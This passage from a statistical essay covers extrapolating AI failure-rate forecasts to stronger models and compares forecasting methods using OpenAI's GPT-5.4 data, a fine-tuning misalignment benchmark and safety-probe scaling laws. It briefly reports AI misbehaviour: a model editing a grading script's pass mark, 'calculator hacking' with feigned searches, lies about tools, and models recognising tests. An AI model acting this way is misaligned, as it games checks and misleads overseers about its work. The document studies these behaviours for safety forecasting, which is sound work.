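King and Zeng instead check whether the new model is inside the *convex hull*, the smallest region without dents that contains all the data. For two covariates, it is a polygon around the points. A new model is inside if some weighted average of the existing models, with no negative weights, has exactly its covariates. Among such averages with a capability of 110, the highest RL compute is 22, so the small model, with 24, is outside. King and Zeng express this check as a linear programming problem, which a computer can solve in seconds even with many covariates.

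They applied it to a common question in political science: what would happen if democracies became autocracies and vice versa? After the switch, 71.6% of the 5,814 country-years (one country in one year) were outside the hull. For example, no autocracy in the data otherwise resembled Canada in 1996, although some resembled Poland in 1990. Researchers had been answering such questions by regression without noticing that most of the cases were extrapolations.

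The hull depends only on the covariates, while leverage also depends on which terms the analyst put in the regression. In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, their reply to critics, King and Zeng prefer distance checks that use only the data when the researcher is unsure of the functional form. Analysts of AI failure rates usually are unsure of it. But for small pools, the hull check is too strict to be very useful. With five covariates, it takes at least six models to enclose any volume, so nearly every new model will fall outside the hull, and leverage at least shows by how much.

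In *On Extrapolating Past the Range of Observed Data When Making Statistical Predictions*, Conn, Johnson and Boveng (2015) extend the idea of leverage from ordinary linear regression to Poisson regressions and hierarchical models. They treat a prediction as an extrapolation if its variance is greater than the largest variance among the observed units. In one simulated wildlife survey, where sampled plots clustered around a base camp, the regression overestimated the number of animals by 57% across the whole area, but by 16% in the part that passed this test. They chose that survey to illustrate the problem, so the improvement will often be smaller. For real counts of ribbon seals in the Bering Sea, two of their three statistical models gave implausibly high numbers along the southern edge of the study area, and most of those predictions failed the test.

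An analyst of AI failures has to apply this test on the log scale. *Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data* points out that the variance of a yes-or-no outcome shrinks towards zero as its probability approaches 0 or 1, which can hide an extrapolation. The same problem arises as failure rates fall. In the pool with capability as its only covariate, the standard error of the typical rate is about 21 failures per 100,000 at a capability of 100, where failures are common, and only 4 at 220, where the line predicts few. The model at 220 would count as an interpolation on the rate scale, which Conn and colleagues use, but it counts as an extrapolation on the log scale, where the variance of its prediction is more than four times the largest in the pool.

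### A new developer or training method

Leverage covers the coefficients that the pool can estimate. A developer with no models in the pool also has an intercept effect *u* and a slope effect *v* about which there are no data, and both keep the full variance of the population of developers. If *c*\* is the new model's capability relative to the average, in units of ten points, they add

$$\sigma_u^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_u\sigma_v\, c^* + \sigma_v^2\, c^{*2}$$

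to the variance of the log rate. Suppose that τ = 0.8 is the spread among models from one developer, that σ<sub>u</sub> is 0.5 and σ<sub>v</sub> is 0.2 per ten points, and that the two effects are uncorrelated. At average capability the new developer adds 0.25, and the interval grows from a factor of 8 to a factor of 11. At 190, which is 5.5 units above the average, the slope effect alone adds 1.21. The interval there grows from a factor of 14 to a factor of 53. These figures leave out the extra uncertainty in the shared line, which also grows if the eight models come from only a few developers.

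Differences between developers' slopes therefore matter little for a new company's ordinary model but a great deal for its most capable one. An analyst with a small pool might drop the slope effects because the data hardly support them. This is harmless within the range of the data, but at 190 it would cut the factor from 53 to 19.

If the developer is already in the pool, its earlier models reduce the variance of *u* and *v*. But the data contain no information about the effect of a training method that no earlier model used. If the prior for that method's coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.5, as before, it adds another 0.25 to the forecast variance, wherever the new model is on the capability scale. If the analyst has a reason to think that the method reduces failures, the prior should have a negative mean, which also lowers the forecast.

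### Allowing for an unknown curve

Adding a squared term to allow for undetected curvature makes the forecast nearly useless in the hypothetical pool, because the term's coefficient is poorly estimated and gets multiplied by a very large number. The interval widens to a factor of about 130 at 190 and about 70,000 at 220. The other ways to handle curvature all use information from outside the pool.

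One is a *discrepancy term*. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, devised it for simulations of physical systems, and illustrated it with data from a radiation release at Tomsk in Russia. They fit the simulation's unknown inputs to observations and at the same time estimate a correction for what the simulation gets wrong even with the best inputs. In a regression for failure rates, the line takes the place of the simulation:

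$$\log \lambda_i = b_0 + b_1 x_i + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

The correction δ is an unknown smooth curve. Its prior is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves under which the heights at any set of points are jointly normal. A common choice gives δ a mean of zero and the covariance

$$\text{Cov}\big(\delta(x), \delta(x')\big) = \sigma_\delta^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x - x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

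The correction δ then takes similar values at similar capabilities, and ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades. With ℓ = 20, the correction at 220 has a correlation of only 4% with the correction at 170, the capability of the nearest model in the pool. The forecast at 220 is therefore almost exactly the line's forecast, but with a wider range. If σ<sub>δ</sub> is 0.5, the factor grows from 27 to about 75. Most of the increase comes from uncertainty about the slope, because the analyst can no longer be sure how much of the trend in the pool belongs to the line and how much to δ.

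The method works well between data points, where nearby observations determine δ. O'Hagan acknowledges that it does not work far beyond them, where the intervals are wide and may still be too narrow. *Inverse Uncertainty Quantification using the Modular Bayesian Approach based on Gaussian Process* (2018), a nuclear engineering paper, similarly warns that what an analyst learns about the discrepancy under one set of conditions may not apply under another. According to *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019), inferences about the main parameters are generally correct only if the true discrepancy averages zero and is independent of the inputs. A discrepancy that grows with capability, the kind that should worry an AI developer most, breaks that condition.

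*Discrepancy Modeling with Intermediate Variables* (2026) limits the size of the discrepancy, which makes it easier to separate from the main model. It also selects the variables that the discrepancy depends on, to reduce the risk of extrapolation. The limit should help to estimate the slope, but if the curve departs from the line much more outside the pool than inside it, the limit will make the range too narrow.

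Another option is to average over several shapes. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, gives each candidate structure *S*<sub>k</sub> a prior probability, updates it with the data and combines the forecasts:

$$p(y^* \mid \text{data}) = \sum_k p(y^* \mid S_k, \text{data})\; p(S_k \mid \text{data})$$

If the straight line and the curve with *c* = 0.0005 start with equal prior weight, the weight on the line rises only to 58%, even if the eight models show no curvature at all. At 220, the line alone gives a 2.5% chance of more than 99 failures per 100,000, while the average of the two gives about a 23% chance. That increase comes almost entirely from the analyst's decision to include the curve, rather than from the data. Any curve the analyst did not include still has a weight of zero.

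Draper's own example shows how much can be missing from the list. In 1980 a working group at Stanford forecast oil prices with ten leading economic models. Under the group's main scenario, the ten forecasts for 1986 averaged about $39 a barrel, with 90% limits of $27 and $51. The actual price was about $13. The models disagreed, but they shared the scenario's assumptions about matters such as supply and demand. The group had also run 11 other scenarios, one of which resembled what happened. By one estimate, governments and companies invested $500 billion in the early 1980s based on such forecasts.

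Instead of listing shapes, an analyst can put a prior on the curvature itself, which Draper calls continuous model expansion. In the next table the prior is normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.0005. Each entry is the factor by which to multiply and divide the central forecast:

| Treatment of curvature | At 180 | At 190 | At 220 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line only | 12 | 14 | 27 |
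| Curvature with a prior | 18 | 35 | 1,300 |
| Curvature fitted freely | 34 | 130 | 70,000 |

A factor of 1,300 means that the eight models support no useful forecast at 220. The same doubt about the curve's shape affects the forecast much less at 180, which is one ordinary step beyond the pool.

Experts can also bound the slope directly. Suppose they agree that beyond 170 the log rate will change by no more than 0.04 per point in either direction. Over ten points, the failure rate could then rise by at most about half or fall by at most about a third. The line gives a typical rate of 9.9 per 100,000 at 170, so the typical rate at 220 must be between 1.3 and 73, and the range for a single new model is about 0.1 to 760. King and Zeng's inequality depends on bounds of the same kind. O'Hagan likewise improves the imaginary machine's discrepancy term by requiring it to slope downwards at two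 points, since friction can only reduce output.

A bound on the slope is easier to discuss than a prior on curvature or on σ<sub>δ</sub>, because experts can picture a slope. Friction is well understood, but nobody has a comparable theory of why an AI model deceives its users, and the experts have mostly seen the same eight models as the analyst. Their bounds would also rule out the curve with *c* = 0.0005, whose slope reaches 0.065 per point at 220.

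### Why a trend might break

The slight curve was only an invented example, but there are good reasons to expect departures from a straight line. One is that developers keep giving their models new tools and powers. A chatbot that can't send email can't leak a document by email, whatever its inclinations. For any kind of failure,

$$\lambda = (\text{opportunities per reply}) \times (\text{failures per opportunity})$$

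Greater capability may well make a model less likely to fail at each opportunity, while new tools give it more opportunities to fail. If a model has ten times as many opportunities as its predecessor and fails at each half as often, it fails five times as often overall. The analyst can partly allow for this by using the number of opportunities, rather than the number of replies, as the exposure. But if no earlier model had a particular power, there are no past data on how often models fail per opportunity to use it.

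Thresholds are another reason. Suppose a harmful action takes ten steps and an agent must get every one right. With a 20% chance of success at each step, 10,000 attempts yield 0.001 completed actions on average. With a 50% chance they yield about ten, and with an 80% chance more than a thousand. Skill at each step improves gradually from model to model, but the weaker models' records contain no failures. The larger gpt-oss model had crossed such a threshold when it found the pass mark in a grading script and changed it, since the smaller model never got that far.

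Such failures can hide behind more common ones. Imagine that careless mistakes occur 20 times per 100,000 replies at a capability of 135 and halve with every 20 points. Deliberate rule-breaking occurs 0.1 times per 100,000 at 135 and doubles with every ten points. Each kind follows a perfectly straight line on the log scale, but an analyst who counts them together gets these rates:

| Capability | Careless mistakes | Rule-breaking | Total | Line fitted to the totals from 100 to 170 |
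|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 0.01 | 67 | 65 |
| 170 | 5.9 | 1.1 | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| 190 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 3.4 |
| 220 | 1.1 | 36 | 37 | 1.3 |

The line is never wrong by more than 8% among the eight models, which no analyst would notice against a residual spread of 0.8, but at 220 it is wrong by a factor of 29. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials always curves upwards unless all the exponentials have the same slope, so forecasts of a total failure rate tend to be too low, even when every component follows its trend exactly. A separate regression for each kind of failure avoids this error if the records are long enough. In a million replies, the model at 170 would break rules about 11 times, so the upward trend in rule-breaking would be visible well before rule-breaking dominated the total.

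Developers react to failures, so the failure rate doesn't depend only on a model's capability. Suppose that the tendency to misbehave doubles with each release and the developer's safety work halves it, so every model fails 20 times per 100,000 replies. The regression then has a slope of zero. This describes the past correctly, but it combines two opposing trends that may not cancel out in the next release. The next model's rate will be 30 if safety work removes only a quarter of the failures, but 4 if a scandal over the last model leads to an overhaul that removes 90%, even though its capability is the same in both cases.

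Developers' responses to failures undermine the exchangeability of the residuals. When a model fails more than expected, developers work to fix it, so its successor will probably fail less than the regression line predicts. They tend to fix the failures that people noticed, so rarer kinds of failure may not become less frequent.

Theory gives little guidance on when the trend will break. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to explain what happens inside AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly as models scale. This is a reason to distrust any extrapolation from behaviour alone, but it doesn't indicate the direction or size of the error.

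### The case for a straight line

The straight line may still be the best central forecast. Leaving out the curvature term biases the forecast by *cq*, where *q* is the value in square brackets in the earlier expression. This value is 2,500 for a new model at 190 and 6,700 for one at 220. Estimating the term removes the bias but adds a variance of (SE × *q*)², where SE is the standard error of *c*. The line therefore has the smaller mean squared error whenever the true value of *c* is less than one standard error from zero, however far the new model is beyond the data.

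In the hypothetical pool, the true curvature is 0.8 standard errors from zero. Although only the fitted curve has the right shape, the line forecasts better at 220. The mean squared error of the log forecast there is 13 for the line and 19 for the curve, so both forecasts are very poor. Some evidence from forecasts that researchers checked against stronger models also suggests that linear models extrapolate better than flexible ones.

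The power law that links training compute to a language model's error in predicting text also supports using a straight line. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, cautions that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism. An analyst can reasonably rely on such a regularity for another step or two, but cannot work out where it ends without a mechanism. Developers also train the model to predict text, whereas its failures are a by-product that they try to remove.

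The trend can break in either direction. New tools and thresholds would make the forecast too low, and an overhaul of safety training would make it too high. An analyst who bends the line upwards for one reason and ignores the others may do worse than one who leaves it straight. The exception is a total over several kinds of failure, where the direction of the error is predictable, but fitting a separate regression to each kind works better than bending the line.

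The analyst can keep the straight line for the central forecast, but none of this justifies its interval, so the width can come from the curvature prior instead. For the next release, at 180, that widens the interval from a factor of 12 to a factor of 18. Once that model has a failure record, the analyst can refit the line with nine models and forecast the next one. A single forecast from 170 to 220 would miss the information from every release in between.

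## Forecasts tested on stronger or later models

The best way to test an extrapolation is on models that are stronger or newer than any used to fit it. Holding out a few models at random and predicting them from the rest mainly tests interpolation, because most of the held-out models have both weaker and stronger neighbours in the remaining data.

For the eight hypothetical models with capabilities from 100 to 170, a random hold-out gives a fair estimate of the error for a new model at 180 but a far too low one at 220. Suppose again that the log failure rate bends slightly upwards and the analyst fits a straight line. If the analyst leaves out one model at a time and predicts it from the other seven, the typical error (the root-mean-square error of the log rate, converted to a factor) is a factor of 2.7. When a line through all eight is used to predict a new model, the typical error is a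 factor of 3.5 at 180, 5.3 at 190 and 37 at 220.

### Forward hold-outs

In a forward hold-out, the analyst sorts the models by capability or release date, and then:

1. fits the regression to the weakest or earliest few;
2. predicts the next model and records the error;
3. adds that model's record, refits, and predicts the one after it, until none are left.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested forecasts of benchmark scores on 38 language models, adding the models in groups by release date. One of their covariates was a capability score calculated from many benchmarks. At each stage they recalculated it from the data available by then, so that later results did not leak into the forecast. An analyst of failure rates who uses a capability index should do the same, since refitting the index with new models can change the values of earlier models.

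A forward test can only check forecasts over distances that the pool contains. If the analyst fits each line to at least four models, the pool of eight gives four forecasts one step ahead but only one forecast four steps ahead. No split of the pool can test a forecast for 220, which is five steps beyond the strongest model. The held-out models should also differ from the fitted models in the other ways that the new model will. To forecast a company's first release, for example, the analyst should hold out all of a developer's models together.

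Every forecast also needs a simple baseline for comparison. The natural one is the *persistence forecast*, which predicts that a new model will fail as often as the model before it. It needs no covariates or fitting, so a regression is worth using only if it is more accurate.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT, then measured the actual rates in about 700,000 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026. They compared three forecasting methods, including regression on earlier models.

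For the paper's own method, deployment simulation, the researchers took real conversations between users and GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a user's message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. The forecast was the share of these replies that the grader flagged.

The regression used an existing safety test called Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. For each category of misbehaviour, the team fitted a line through GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2:

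$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta$$

*x* is the share of unsafe replies in the test, and *q* is the rate in actual use. The forecast is the line's value of *q* at GPT-5.4's test result. A test of the same kind of misbehaviour ought to be a better covariate than general capability. But the team fitted a separate line for each category, without partial pooling, so each line's two coefficients are estimated from only three data points. The test covers only nine of the 20 categories, all of them types of disallowed content.

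The third method was the persistence forecast, which uses GPT-5.2's rates. The results for the nine categories, per 100,000 replies, were:

| Category | Replay | Regression | Persistence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Violence | 11.5 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.9 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
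| Other sexual content | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 | 39.0 |

### The regression for hateful content

We can reproduce the regression for hate from the published figures:

| Model | Unsafe replies in the test | Rate in use per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 |
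| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 (to be predicted) |

A least-squares fit to the three earlier models gives log *q* = 2.67 + 0.16 log *x*, with *x* in per cent. At *x* = 5.7%, the line predicts *q* = 19.0. Williams and colleagues got 18.6 because they used exact counts and added half a failure to each count to avoid zeros. The same adjustment turns GPT-5.2's rate of 17.8 into a persistence forecast of 17.9.

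All three forecasts for hate were too low. The actual rate was 2.1 times the regression's forecast, 2.2 times the persistence forecast and 1.6 times the replay forecast. The regression did little better than persistence because the test results were almost no help in predicting the rate in use. GPT-5 gave unsafe replies in the test more than five times as often as GPT-5.2, yet it produced less hateful content in use. The fitted slope is 0.16, with a standard error of 0.53, so the forecast is close to an average of the three earlier rates. Fitting a line to three points leaves only one degree of freedom, and the standard 95% prediction interval runs from about 1/200,000 of the forecast to about 200,000 times the forecast.

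For hate, GPT-5.4's test result was within the range of the earlier models' results. The regression's two worst errors came in categories where the covariate was much less informative. In the test for non-violent wrongdoing, earlier models had given unsafe replies between 7.7% and 16.3% of the time, and GPT-5.4 gave none. The regression extrapolated far below its data to a forecast of 0.7, and the outcome was 16 times higher. For extremism, the three earlier models had given no unsafe replies. After the half-failure adjustment, their test results could differ only because the number of prompts differed, so the slope was meaningless. The forecast was at least 30 times too low.

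Across the nine categories, the geometric mean error is a factor of 2.9 for the regression, 1.6 for persistence and 1.5 for replay. Averaging each category's three earlier log rates, without the test as a covariate, would have given 2.0, so the covariate made the regression's forecasts worse. Partially pooling the slopes across categories would probably have reduced the two worst errors.

### A trend that worked once

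A different regression would have done much better on GPT-5.4. If we fit a line to each category's log rate against release order, using GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, it predicts all nine outcomes to within a factor of 1.4, with a geometric mean error of 1.2. For hate, it predicts 31. This method uses only past rates and is more accurate than replay.

The same method fails one release earlier, for GPT-5.2. A line through GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 predicts a rate of 127 for hate, but the actual rate was 17.8. Over the nine categories, the method's geometric mean error is 3.3, against 1.5 for persistence. Having only two earlier models partly explains the failure, but the three used for GPT-5.4 are not a solid basis either. The good result for GPT-5.4 is also closer to one success than to nine, since a change in safety training can affect several categories at once. We also chose this regression after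 seeing the outcomes, a mistake that registering forecasts in advance is meant to prevent.

### Replay against persistence

Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed count. If the grader flagged *K* of *N* replies and the forecast was *p*, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K \log p + (N - K)\log(1 - p)\right]$$

Replay had a lower (better) loss than the regression in six of nine categories, and a lower loss than persistence in 11 of all 20. But its average loss over the 20 was slightly higher than persistence's, so the results did not support the study's main hypothesis that replay would do better (*p* = 0.66).

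This score gives most of the weight to common failures. Forecasting half the true rate is penalized 100 times as heavily for a category with 300 failures per 100,000 as for one with three. For fabricated facts, the outcome was 322 per 100,000, while replay forecast 127 and persistence forecast 268. For lies about tools, the outcome was 207, while replay forecast 198 and persistence forecast 65. These two categories nearly cancel when the two methods' scores are compared, and *calculator hacking* accounts for most of the remaining difference. A safety team may care more about a rare category such as extremism, which hardly affects the average.

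The two methods were about equally good when error is measured as a factor. Based on the published rates, the median error was a factor of 1.47 for replay and 1.53 for persistence. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual log rates across three releases. This mostly reflects the fact that some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, which any method based on past data would predict. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for persistence.

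Replay beat persistence in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This comparison favours replay, because the error of a persistence forecast is the change itself, so choosing categories with large changes means choosing those where persistence did badly. Nobody can know which categories those are before the release. Replay's success at predicting the direction of change is better evidence. For disallowed content, it correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 large changes over three releases, while the Challenging Prompts test got seven right.

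The team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, but improved the replay method and registered new ones on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They later corrected a mistake in the regression and GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which had been mistyped as 74 instead of 267.7. Both corrections made replay's results worse. The *p*-value for its advantage over the regression rose from 0.006 to 0.047, and Williams and colleagues say this should no longer count as a confirmatory result.

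### Where the replay forecast went wrong

The largest error, a factor of 21, was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2. Persistence predicted 11.0, which was also too low, but only by a factor of 3.2.

To find the cause of such errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Apart from sampling noise, any difference between the resulting rates and those in actual use must come from the simulated environment, such as tools that respond differently. The difference between these replay rates and those from replaying GPT-5.2's conversations is the effect of using older conversations. Most of the large errors came from the environment. Without the errors from the environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team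 thinks the main cause was a mismatch in the software that generated the replies, which it has since fixed.

Simulating tools is harder when an agent edits files and calls outside services. For coding agents inside OpenAI, the team had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. A GPT-5.4 judge compared real and simulated work and at first mistook the simulated work for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model also had the original conversation, the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

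Models rarely recognise replay as a test, an advantage that comparisons of error rates don't show. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to classify conversations, labelled as tests 5.4% of real ones, 5.1% of replayed ones and almost all of the conventional safety and capability tests. If more capable models recognise tests more often, a regression on their failure rates can have a false downward slope, a problem that replay largely avoids.

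Replay's other advantage is that it can reveal a kind of failure that earlier models did not show. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, so a regression on earlier models would have had no examples of it and probably no category for it. Williams and colleagues showed in hindsight that an automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before release. But replay cannot measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages.

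The forecasts also depend on having recent conversations. When the team repeated them with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that 95% of forecasts from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. The errors were far larger for the six categories most connected with agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. WildChat contains few conversations of that kind. A similar loss of accuracy is likely whenever people use a new model in ways that the old conversations don't cover.

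GPT-5.4 came only about three months after GPT-5.2, so the test was easy for persistence. The study provides little evidence of how well any of the three methods would work after a much larger jump in capability. Replay also needs the finished model, whereas persistence and a regression on planned compute can both be used before training starts.

### Predicting five stronger models from twelve weaker ones

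*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasts over a larger jump. It tries to predict whether fine-tuning (further training on a small data set) will make a model misbehave more. Its benchmark combines 17 models, 32 data sets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery, deception and resisting shutdown. Some data sets contain subtly flawed answers, such as business advice that praises bad ideas, and others are harmless.

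The researchers measured each kind of misbehaviour with 200 multiple-choice questions that each had one misaligned answer, and sampled every model's answer 20 times. They counted a misbehaviour as having *emerged* if the misaligned answer became significantly more common after fine-tuning, and the increase was larger than harmless fine-tuning typically causes in the same model.

The researchers fitted their forecaster to the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which measures capability, the weaker models score from 9 to 23 and the stronger ones from about 24 to 37. The strongest model therefore scores about 14 points above the best model used for fitting, a gap as wide as the weaker models' whole range. The test also used data sets that were not used in the fitting, which left 426 combinations of model, data set and misbehaviour.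 Misbehaviour emerged in 95 of them.

The forecaster is a logistic regression with four covariates. Two of them come from AI models that inspect the fine-tuning data and rate how they might affect behaviour. The table gives each covariate's weight, in standardised units, and the accuracy of the regression without it:

| Covariate | Weight | AUROC without it |
|---|---|---|
| How often this misbehaviour emerged in the training runs | +0.96 | 0.655 |
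| How broadly the data encourage misbehaviour | +2.40 | 0.809 |
| How coherently the data encourage this misbehaviour | −0.50 | 0.802 |
| The model's own rate before fine-tuning | −0.19 | 0.782 |

AUROC is the probability that the forecaster ranks a random case where misbehaviour emerged above a random case where it didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. With all four covariates, the forecaster's AUROC was 0.797, or 0.801 after the researchers added their validation data to the fit. The two ratings of the data have a correlation of 0.97, which explains why dropping either one doesn't make the forecasts worse and why one has an odd negative weight. Dropping both lowers the AUROC to 0.736.

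The probabilities had a mean squared error of 0.134, compared with 0.173 for a forecaster who gave every case the overall frequency of 22%. Leading AI models did worse when they only read a sample of the data and gave a probability, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.65. The AUROCs of three of them rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76 when they also saw how weaker models had behaved after fine-tuning on the same data. Results from weaker models therefore help predict the behavior of stronger ones, though most of the gain came from the first weaker model in the list.

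### Simple and flexible models outside the range

Chen and colleagues also tried more flexible methods, including neural networks and boosted decision trees, which can fit curves and interactions. On new data sets but familiar, weaker models, these reached an AUROC of up to 0.95, compared with 0.92 for logistic regression. On the five stronger models, logistic regression reached 0.79 and the flexible methods only 0.74 to 0.77, so choosing a method by its results on weaker models would have meant choosing a less accurate one.

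The researchers avoided this by leaving out one of the 12 weaker models at a time, and logistic regression came narrowly first. The evidence for simple models is still modest. The standard error of the AUROC is about 0.03, so the gap on the stronger models is one or two standard errors. The gap is somewhat more reliable than that suggests, because the methods were compared on the same cases.

The greater strength of the five models may not have made the task harder. The AUROC was also about 0.80 when the researchers split the models at random and again held out both models and data sets. The choice of covariates explains this apparent contradiction of the warning about random hold-outs. Capability isn't one of the four covariates, and three of them don't depend on which model the developer fine-tunes. The forecaster mainly estimates how harmful a data set is, so it has little to extrapolate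 when the model changes. A regression with a capability slope would be much more vulnerable to extrapolation error.

The new model's own earlier rate added little. Removing it lowered the AUROC by only 0.015, and its coefficient was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for cases that share a data set. The benchmark measures whether fine-tuning *raises* the failure rate, so the earlier rate is already subtracted, and a model's past record may still help predict the rate itself. In the OpenAI study, which predicted the rate itself, the previous model's record was one of the best predictors available.

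In the benchmark, the forecaster can read the data that will change the model's behaviour, and each data set has about 1,000 examples. A developer preparing a release also knows its own training data, but that data is vastly larger, and the training usually includes reinforcement learning, which Chen and colleagues did not test. They caution that multiple-choice answers are only a proxy for behaviour in open conversation. Still, the results suggest that a description of the training data could be a better covariate than a label such as "written principles", at least for developers who can inspect the data.

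### Loss and probe accuracy

Some properties of AI models are much easier to extrapolate than failure rates. The clearest case is the training loss, the error that training directly minimises. Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026), in *Predict before you train*, studied models that classify jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. They fitted this formula to 136 small training runs:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + L_\infty$$

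*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of jets in training, and *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became. The researchers then trained five larger models, the largest with 113 times the compute of the biggest run in the fit. The formula predicted all five losses to within 0.66%.

That accuracy is less remarkable than it sounds, because the loss fell by only 3.5% from the smallest to the largest of the five models. The formula still predicted most of that fall, although the data could not determine *L*<sub>∞</sub>. The formula also had great advantages over a regression for failure rates, since all the models shared one design, one data source and one training procedure, and the fit used 136 points to estimate five coefficients.

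*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) warns that even these forecasts become less certain the further they extrapolate, and that changing the data or training procedure can change the curve. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey of published scaling laws that found them hard to reproduce, and unreliable when fitted to small models. A developer's next model usually involves new data and procedures, so the results on jets are close to a best case.

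Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, extrapolated something closer to safety. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity and detects, for instance, a harmful request. Wu and Wei measured its error as 1 minus the AUROC and found that, with plenty of labelled examples, the error falls as a power of model size:

$$E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}$$

They fitted this law, and a second one for the number of labelled examples, to the smallest models in a family and predicted the error of the next size up. The prediction was within 0.02 of the actual error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the errors of the two largest models in the fit, plotted against the logarithm of size, came within 0.02 in only 54% of cases. Fitting to more model sizes also helped. In one family, 7 of 12 predictions were within 0.02 with three sizes, and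 10 of 12 were with six.

A margin of 0.02 is generous for large models, however. For probes that detect false statements in the Qwen2.5 family, the fitted law implies that the error falls by only about 0.01 between 32 and 72 billion parameters, so a persistence forecast would also have been within the margin. Doubling the model size multiplies the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 but by 0.93 in Ministral-3, so an analyst could not use one family's slope to forecast the other's error. Wu and Wei's forecasts are useful before a release, but they predict how well a monitor will detect a problem, not how often the problem will occur.

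### Forecasts of agent scores for early 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast how well AI agents would perform about a year later. They first used a straight line to predict the best models' Elo rating from the release date; Elo is a score based on which of two answers people prefer. They then predicted the benchmark score from the rating with an S-shaped curve, of the same form as in item response theory.

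They had compared this method with five others in the forward test on 38 models. Predicting Elo from the date, and then the best models' scores from Elo, had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, against 12.5 points for predicting the scores directly from the date. Replacing Elo with a capability score based on many benchmarks reduced the error slightly, to 8.2 points, but more of the leading models had Elo ratings. Starting from training compute instead of the date gave larger errors, 10.5 points with the capability score and 19.7 points with Elo. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the test gave little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

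"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted that by January 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and agents with only basic tools and instructions would solve 54%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it predicted 66% for the best agents and 55% for the basic ones. It also predicted a score of 0.73 on RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering and where 1 is the level of a human expert.

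SWE-bench Verified offers the clearest comparison. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, one of the highest scores announced by then. The forecast of 87% was about six points too high, with a predicted failure rate of 13% against an actual rate of 19%. That is still a good forecast, because a public system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 62.2% around the time it was made, and predicting no change would have missed by about 19 points. The lower forecast of 54% is harder to judge, because it assumed that agents would use no extra computation while working, and by 2026 the leading models reasoned at length before acting. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this assumption could make their forecasts too low.

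Release date worked as a covariate because developers compete to raise these scores, which had climbed steadily for years. Failure rates in use have changed less steadily. In five of OpenAI's nine categories of disallowed content, the rate changed direction at every release from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The failure rate for hate content more than tripled, then halved, then doubled, while the models' capabilities kept improving.

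## Combining the prediction with the new model's own results

The regression's forecast is the best estimate available until the new model has its own results. The forecast then serves as a prior distribution, which is updated by Bayes' rule with each batch of results from tests or early use.

### Turning the forecast into a prior

The regression gives the new model's log failure rate a centre and a spread. Updating is easiest with a gamma prior, so the analyst looks for the gamma distribution with the same spread on the log scale. That spread depends only on the shape α:

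$$\text{Var}(\log \lambda) = \psi'(\alpha)$$

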